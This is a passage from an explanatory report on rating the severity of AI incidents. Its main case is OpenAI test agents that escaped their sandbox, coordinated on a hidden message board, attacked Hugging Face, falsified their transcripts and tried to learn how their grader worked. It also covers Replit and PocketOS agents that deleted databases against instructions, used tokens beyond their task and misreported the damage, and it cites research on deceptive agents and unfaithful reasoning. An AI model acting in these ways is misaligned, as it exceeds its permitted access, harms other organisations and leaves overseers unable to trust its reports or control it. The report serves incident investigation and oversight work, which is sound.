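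Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the top categories may warrant closer examination when priorities are set. A regulator who followed that ranking would start with the harm that the database rarely records.

### How the OECD's monitor rates severity

The OECD also uses a language model, but relies on less evidence and acts sooner. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o models then classify AI-related events as incidents, hazards or neither. If articles about the same event lead to different classifications, the monitor uses the most common one.

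When the system adds an event to the monitor, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, generates the severity rating and other details from three articles, which the system chooses by the ranking of their news outlets. The system collects further articles for only four days. The OECD does not independently verify the information in the articles.

Speed helps spot new problems, but early reports are often wrong about harm. After the Cruise crash, for example, a rating based on three articles from the first morning could have relied on the company's incorrect statement that its taxi had stopped immediately. Among the automated-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AIID, reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. The OECD's system would probably treat an article that late as a separate event.

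### Rating other systems' incidents

In both trackers, a model rates an event from articles that other people wrote, so a reader who opens the same articles can find a death the model overlooked. An AI agent that rates its own error may also supply the evidence. It could then apply the scale correctly and still reach the wrong level because its account left out something it did. The agreement figures from MIT's pilot do not measure whether an agent's account of itself is complete.

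Anthropic makes the models that the MIT tracker has used, OpenAI makes those that the OECD's monitor uses, and both companies' products appear in incidents. A model that rates a news story about its developer's product did not take part in the event, but its developer trained it and has a stake in the rating. The pilot did not test whether models rate their own developers' incidents more leniently. Researchers could check this fairly easily by having models from several companies rate the same incidents.

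## Who assessed the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. At least five parties have since assessed the attack, but none gave it a severity level. They disagree about whether the law required a report. The outside researchers who read the agents' transcripts worked within limits set by OpenAI.

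### What happened and who noticed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and prove its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and agents given those targets looked for ways to cheat. They found each other through an internal service for installing software. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the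 attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents obtained production credentials, ran code on 41 of the production "workers" that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. The report also shows that OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to notice a problem.

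| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged activity in the research network; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the software service; staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it, and shut it down |
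| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
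| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The decision on 27 June was effectively a severity rating. The on-call staff knew that agents were passing messages and using the service to move through the network, but judged this not serious enough to stop a test. As with Cruise's "minor collision", a quick low rating let the event continue. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered.

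### What each company could see

Hugging Face suspected from the start that an AI agent had acted on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). The company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI came forward, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

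Neither company could have assessed the attack alone. Hugging Face could see the damage to its systems, but not whose agents were responsible, how many took part or what they were looking for. OpenAI had the transcripts, but connected its agents to the attack only when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them.

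In its report, OpenAI is candid about the missed warnings and admits that some could have led to an earlier response. Overall, though, it describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents to coincide. But agents at OpenAI had been building message boards since May, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already documented 44 cases at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

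OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence that the system would catch the next attack, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like. In October, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

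How severe the event looks also depends on when the assessor says it ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI treats this as separate activity because it did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. That is true, but the later agents got in partly by using key material that agents involved in the earlier incident had left behind. An assessor who rated both as one event would see a company losing control of its agents for weeks, which is more worrying than a three-day break-in.

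### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI first offered them two days at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data.

The extra visits gave the investigators more evidence and let them correct a mistake. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, all with the agents' raw chains of thought. "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought it meant a phase of some project.

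OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators tested whether the set was complete. They picked 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If OpenAI had withheld many transcripts, many of the messages would have had no match. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the matches that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could do this check only because they had both the transcripts and the board's messages.

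OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but the investigators reached a different view of the motive. They found that agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but wrongly assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained as intended. An AI model classified 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, labeling about 60 as mainly wanting to learn how the grading worked and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

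Stealing answers spoils a test, but studying how to defeat the grader is potentially more severe because the model could use the same skill against any system that checks its work.

### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators valued this use at about $400,000. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August, so the free use is unlikely to have made its report more favourable.

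The need for future access is a more plausible source of pressure. The investigators state that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they say this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few paid consultants would disclose this, but readers still cannot tell which passages it changed.

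OpenAI also had considerable control over what the investigators examined. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last of these. It is a fair question, but the answer places part of the cause in the test, and no matching question covered OpenAI's own decisions. The agreement left out:

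- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it;
- how far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how well OpenAI investigated the attack and planned its repairs.

Judging actual harm requires knowing the extent of the breach, and judging potential harm requires knowing what else the agents might have done. The investigators therefore could not have produced a full severity rating even if asked.

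The investigation also covered only a short period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. Both periods exclude the warnings in May and the break-in of 19 July.

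OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report had more than a hundred, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could not publish over OpenAI's objection, but they could state on the first page whether an important redaction had gone unexplained. They wrote that none had. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis and tone.

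Critics object most to the questions the assessment left out. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures. He said it was still unclear what the company knew and when. Quinn Emanuel answered that question about Cruise, although Cruise was paying for the work. The METR team was more financially independent than Quinn Emanuel but had much less access. It spoke in depth with nine researchers.

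The investigators reply that early, limited access is much better than none. OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, its staff answered questions during a busy period, and the company supplied more data each time the investigators asked. They call the exercise a strong precedent. It produced facts that were missing from OpenAI's account or differed from it, but if the precedent is followed, the next company will also be able to choose the dates and the questions.

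### Altered records and an unreliable reader

About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained entries the agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments. The investigators cannot rule out subtler ones, and their search missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher.

The agents had some ability to change the record of their own actions, which makes it weaker evidence than a flight recorder, which pilots cannot edit. The message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the service that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system.

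The best way to check for altered records is to compare them with records the agents could not reach. The investigators had one such comparison for the end of the attack. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at the same time.

The volume of evidence was a second problem. The investigators had six days to examine 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each transcript had only two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and 130,000 hours to read them all, which is about 65 years of full-time work.

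They therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues report three limits on the result:

- *Errors.* The model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some mistakes for a while and expect that others remain.
- *Bias.* The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.
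- *Possible deception.* The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and might have done so again while reading about them. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

A severity rating based on such summaries could easily be too low. A model from another company could have read a sample of the same transcripts as a check. But OpenAI would have had to send its models' private reasoning to a competitor, or run a freely available model on its own computers.

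The investigators needed a model to cover so much material in the time they had, and they spot-checked its work where they could. They are still less confident in their understanding of this attack than in their understanding of simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

### Reportable in Europe but not in California

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His conclusion is hard to dispute under three of the law's four categories, because nobody was hurt and no known damage came near $1 billion.

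The remaining category, deception of the developer, is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But that exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym measures hacking, so agents that falsified their records to fool a grader arguably fell within the category. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test rather than escape its control, and that nothing they did materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of falsified records, so the public had little basis for arguing deception at the time.

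His office has since told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since companies would otherwise have to report even their most routine security problems to the state. But in this case a developer lost control of hundreds of agents without knowing it, and the incident still did not meet the threshold for reporting.

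OpenAI notified the European authorities, and Bastians and Herbosch argue that the EU's AI Act required it to. That is probably easiest to establish under the Code of Practice's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, because the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are harder to show in this case.

OpenAI's duty might be less clear if only the unreleased model had been involved. The duty applies to companies that provide general-purpose models, and a company could argue that it does not "provide" a research prototype it never intended to release.

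The assessments are hard to compare because each answered a different question.

| Assessor | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | What happened to its own systems? | An intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, broke in |
| OpenAI | How did its agents get out, and what should it repair? | An unusual combination of causes defeated several controls |
| California's emergency office | Did SB 53 require a report? | No |
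| Bastians and Herbosch | Did the EU's AI Act require a report? | Yes |
| Wijk and colleagues | What did the agents do, and why? | About 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn about the grader |

The attack would be a high priority under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues proposed, because OpenAI lost control of its agents, but it would rank lowest on a scale that counts only casualties.

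### Proposals for deeper and compulsory investigations

METR had described a fuller investigation on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The table compares the access METR proposed, as The Decoder summarises it, with the access the investigators received.

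| METR's proposal | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model behind about 95% of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
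| Remove parts of the training data and measure the effect (for the most thorough investigations) | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on site |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because it had encrypted the model and restricted access after the attack. These restrictions were a sensible precaution against another break-in, but they meant nobody could test how the model would have behaved if, for example, its task had been possible or it had received a direct warning.

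METR's proposal still needs the company's consent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for a non-profit that studies AI policy, would have legislators remove that choice. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Make companies report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
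4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data companies must preserve.
6. Test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to correct failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these proposals address problems in the Hugging Face case. With reliable attribution, Hugging Face could have learned within hours whose agents were in its systems. A duty to report near misses might have covered the events of late June and early July, when agents had taken over an internal service but had not yet entered Hugging Face. The proposed legal protection resembles the waiver for pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA, although a large company has more ways than a pilot to benefit from a lenient rule.

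Legally required investigations would also relieve the pressure the METR team described, because researchers would not have to worry that a company might not invite them back after a harsh report. A company could still influence the result if it chose the investigator, as Cruise did.

The third recommendation depends on a severity rating, because somebody has to decide which incidents are "sufficiently serious". If the company decides, it can avoid an investigation by choosing a low rating. The person on call on 27 June might have chosen a low rating in good faith.

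### What followed

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the attack. OpenAI's leaders now want the state to strengthen SB 53, though they opposed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

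The notice did not automatically lead to an outside inquiry in Brussels. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

Other incidents came to light over the same months. Mission Local reports that agents at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems, and that Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover any of these. KQED describes another unreleased OpenAI model that left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In an earlier test, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. It did so, and then, without being asked, built a way to reach the wider internet. The public learned of most such cases because a company chose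 to disclose them, so the list does not show which laboratory has had the most.

In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. As of 5 November, METR listed no separate investigation of the intrusions by Anthropic's agents.

OpenAI is now developing its own severity framework, which it says will define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. Its examples of such behaviours are attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to defeat another organisation's security. For misbehaviour during training, the responses it names are to contain it immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. OpenAI does not say in the report how many levels there will be or what separates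 them.

The examples describe what an agent did, whether or not anyone was harmed, so the framework could cover near misses. The message board that staff found on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, would have matched the example of unauthorised coordination. But OpenAI's own staff would still choose the level, and outsiders cannot check their choice until the company publishes the definitions.

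## What AI agents have said about their own errors

Few people whose AI agent does damage can call in investigators, so many ask the agent what happened. Two company founders did this after agents deleted their databases, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both agents immediately took the blame and described the deletion as irreversible, but both founders later got their data back.

### Replit's agent scores itself

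Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. He told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the app's database anyway. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

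Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its answers. In a leading question quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent agreed that it had, called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and later said that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to score the severity out of 100, it answered 95.

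The scale had no defined levels, so the score of 95 is less precise than it looks. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) says the agent was asked to rank the severity of its actions, which suggests that the 95 was a rating of conduct. Deleting live data against an explicit order might justify that score. As a rating of actual harm, a 95 makes sense only if the data was permanently lost.

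The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide described the feature as reversing database changes, so he could have checked the agent's claim in a few minutes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged it.

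SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent could have answered that it did not know. SaaStr writes that the false answer "nearly prevented data recovery". A user who believes that nothing can be saved may stop trying, and the wrong rating would then have caused the permanent loss it described.

The agent also said, according to Fortune, that it had destroyed "months of work". This was doubtful at best, because the app was nine days old, though Lemkin may have spent longer collecting the contacts. Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, said the episode was "not a catastrophic software failure".

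The agent seems to have understated problems while reporting on its own progress and overstated them once an angry user confronted it. Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that it was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Outsiders cannot examine this pattern properly because Lemkin published selected posts and screenshots, not the full sequence of prompts.

### The PocketOS confession

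The second founder, Jer Crane, runs PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, his company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage unit that held the company's live database. Railway, the cloud company hosting the volume, carried out the command immediately.

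Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reproduces what the agent wrote when the founder asked it to explain itself, and calls it a confession "on the record, in writing". The table shows the agent's account next to the other evidence.

| Question | What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | It deleted a database volume that nobody had asked it to delete | Crane and Railway published the same command |
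| What did it check first? | Nothing; it did not read Railway's documentation | The session transcript would show which documents it opened, but Crane did not publish it |
| Why did it do it? | It guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment | None |
| Which rules did it break? | Every principle it had been given | It quoted two rules, one against guessing and one on "git commands", which manage code; this command went to Railway, so the second did not strictly apply |
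| Could anyone undo it? | No; the action was irreversible | Railway recovered the data |

The first row is the most reliable, because Crane and Railway had opposing interests but published the same line of code. Crane blamed Railway publicly and had contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and adds that the agent used an access token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found on the user's machine.

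In the confession as Crane quotes it, the agent never mentions the token. Crane says the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task, and that he had created the token only for managing web addresses. Using it may be the most important step for a security investigator, because nobody had given the agent that access for the job. Because the confession is so self-critical, a reader could easily assume it was complete.

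The agent's claim that the deletion was irreversible had a better basis than the Replit agent's did. *Postgress volume lost* (2026) records that when another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied that this command caused "an immediate, permanent deletion". An agent or a person who had read Railway's documentation would have reached the same conclusion, which was wrong because Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen, according to Abdelwahab, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

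Crane restored a three-month-old backup in the meantime. On the Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

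Anyone rating the harm on Saturday would reasonably have recorded the permanent loss of three months of bookings, but by Monday it had turned out to be a weekend of disruption. The rating of a deletion therefore needs a date, and an early rating should be a range, as the first ratings of Fukushima should have been. In this case, the range would have run from temporary disruption to permanent loss. In the example of the hospital's deleted appointments, whether the provider had to report under EU rules also depended largely on recovery of the data.

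Public records of the PocketOS case describe the data loss differently. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 27 April, records "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* notes that Railway helped recover the data.

### How an account can be wrong without a lie

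When a language model explains an earlier action, it normally works from the text of the session, which includes its instructions, its previous outputs and the results its tools returned. It can produce a plausible explanation from this text without remembering why it acted. In the PocketOS confession, the agent quotes the rules and then lists what it failed to do, and a second model given the same transcript could have written most of this. The account may still be a useful summary, but it adds little to the transcript.

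The wording of the question also affects the answer. Lemkin's question assumed guilt, and he had already had the agent write an apology email the day before. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, shows how far a model may follow a false premise. The blogger told ChatGPT that a month earlier it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and asked it to revisit that advice.

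An investigator can test whether the way a question is asked affects a model's severity rating by giving the same transcript to several fresh copies of the model and changing only the question. Suppose copies accused of destroying the database give an average score of 95, and copies asked neutrally to rate the event give an average of 40. The 55-point difference would then come from how the question was asked.

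An AI cannot see some relevant facts from within its session. The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS could not see the hosting companies' backups, and a chatbot normally cannot see what its own developer is doing. In January 2026 news organisations reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had admitted to lapses after it generated sexualised images of real people. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objects that there was no evidence xAI had found any failures or was changing anything. Five days later Grok was still producing such images. The news reports had treated an AI self-report as a company report, although nobody at xAI had made the statement.

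### What experiments show about models' explanations

An agent's chain of thought is in one respect better evidence than a later confession, because the model writes it before acting, so an angry user's questions cannot influence it. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought described a plan to cheat in a test by skipping checks on its code. But they also warn, citing research from 2023, that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

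*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, measured the mismatch in newer models. The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

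In another test, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. An investigator who counted only transcripts that mention cheating would have found hardly any of it. The test used short questions, so the percentages do not apply to an agent that works for hours.

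METR disputed the most pessimistic reading of such results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, also from 2025. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it. METR used clues that took several steps to work out, and found that when the models used a clue, they almost always showed those steps in their reasoning. If that holds more generally, a chain of thought is a fairly good record of a complicated plan, such as breaking into another company's network, but a poor record of small influences, such as why an agent chose to delete a volume instead of asking for help.

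Explanations that a model gives afterwards have a different weakness, which is that they may not describe how the model reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

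The model had no motive to lie about how it calculated. It could not observe its own calculation, and the school method is the explanation that appears most often in text. "I panicked" and "I guessed" may be explanations of the same kind. People often write such things after making a mistake, so a model is likely to write them too, whether or not anything like panic or guessing took place inside it.

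Models may have limited access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), another Anthropic study, Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced inside a model. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It seldom reported an injected thought when there was none, so these were not just lucky guesses.

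A second experiment in the same study is closer to an incident interview. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, it tended to accept the word as intentional and invent a reason for it. The model apparently used its internal activity, not just the text, to judge what it had intended, but Lindsey could also make it claim an intention it never had.

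Developers have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, and the newer ones may describe themselves more accurately. But a 20% success rate is far too low for an investigator to accept an agent's statement that a deletion was accidental.

### Deliberate concealment

Other accounts are false because the agent acted to hide something. METR looked for such cases in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided internal models and non-public information, according to The Decoder. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the counts. By June 2026 it listed 44 incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention:

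- 25 involved both overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception.
- In 5, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.
- In none did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs.

The last count is the most reassuring for an investigator, because it means routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it. But it predates the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents falsified entries in some of their own transcripts.

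Agents deceived people in 57% of these 44 incidents, but the rate across all incidents could be different because the sample was not random. Eighteen cases came from METR's own tests, where staff chose the most interesting from a larger number. Staff had found more than 100 solutions that they considered cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining 2 anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

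METR rates these cases by how much oversight somebody would have needed to catch or stop the agent, and doesn't consider harm. It has four tiers for overreach and four for deception. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within their task, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. This method is similar to the half of Europe's aviation score that measures how many barriers an event got past. METR can therefore rate an agent's lie even if nobody lost anything by it.

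METR assigned each incident to a tier, and Claude Opus 4.7 then placed it within that tier. Seven of the 44 incidents came from Anthropic's report on the same model, so in those cases Claude was rating the conduct of copies of itself. METR's choice of tier limits the effect of any leniency.

### What records can confirm

An investigator can test most of what an agent says about its actions and much less of what it says about its reasons.

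| Part of the account | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Logs held by the service that received its commands | The agent may be able to edit logs within its own reach |
| What its instructions were | Stored system and user prompts | The user or the developer may not release them |
| What it read before acting | The transcript's record of tool use | Opening a document does not show that the agent took it into account |
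| How much it damaged | The state of the tool or database before and after | Nobody may have saved the earlier state |
| Whether the damage is permanent | An attempt by the hosting company to restore the data | It can take days |
| Why it acted | The chain of thought from the time, and repeated trials | Reasoning can be incomplete; trials need access to the model |

AI companies keep some of this evidence only briefly, or not at all. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed with some customers to store nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an investigation needs more time, and setting a longer period from the start where an incident could be more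 severe.

Even complete logs may support two explanations. Ezell and colleagues discuss a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The same data would be stolen either way. The chain of thought might show which happened, but the public advisories omitted such details.

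When the reasoning is missing or unclear, an investigator can rerun the event instead of asking the agent about it. The PocketOS agent wrote in its confession that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Investigators could put the same model back at the point where it met the credential problem and run it 100 times, then run it another 100 times with an added instruction stating that the volume also holds live customer data. If it deleted the volume 30 times in the first set and never in the second, the results would support its explanation. If it deleted the volume about 30 times in both sets, its belief about the staging environment probably made little difference.

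## Whether training makes models report their own misconduct

An investigator can rerun an event only after somebody has noticed it, and models often don't point out their own mistakes. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared how 14 language models described their usual behaviour with what they did in everyday tasks. In 96.4% of answers, the models chose "explicit admission" as their way of correcting a mistake, but they did this in only 22.9% of cases in their work. Their self-descriptions were not always too favourable. In 60.7% of answers, they said they made no visible check after feedback, but the observed figure was 36.6%.

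Researchers have tried to close this gap by training models to admit misconduct. In tests, the trained models usually admitted when they had broken an instruction. Classifying an incident also requires an estimate of the harm, which these experiments hardly measured.

### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method with four steps:

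1. The model answers a user's request as usual.
2. A system message then asks it for a "confession", which is a report on that answer.
3. The model writes the report in three parts. It lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a second model acts as judge and scores the report for completeness and accuracy. The first model gets a reward based on that score.

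The score for the report never affects the reward for the answer. If a model cheats on a programming test, it keeps the reward for passing and can earn a second reward by admitting that it cheated. This resembles the FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who report to NASA, except that the FAA's waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations.

The judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect honest reports to earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Denying the cheating in the report might also work half the time, but an honest report is easy to write because the model can show how the trick worked, which gives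 the judge one specific claim to check. If the judge accepts honest reports more than half the time, they earn more reward than denials.

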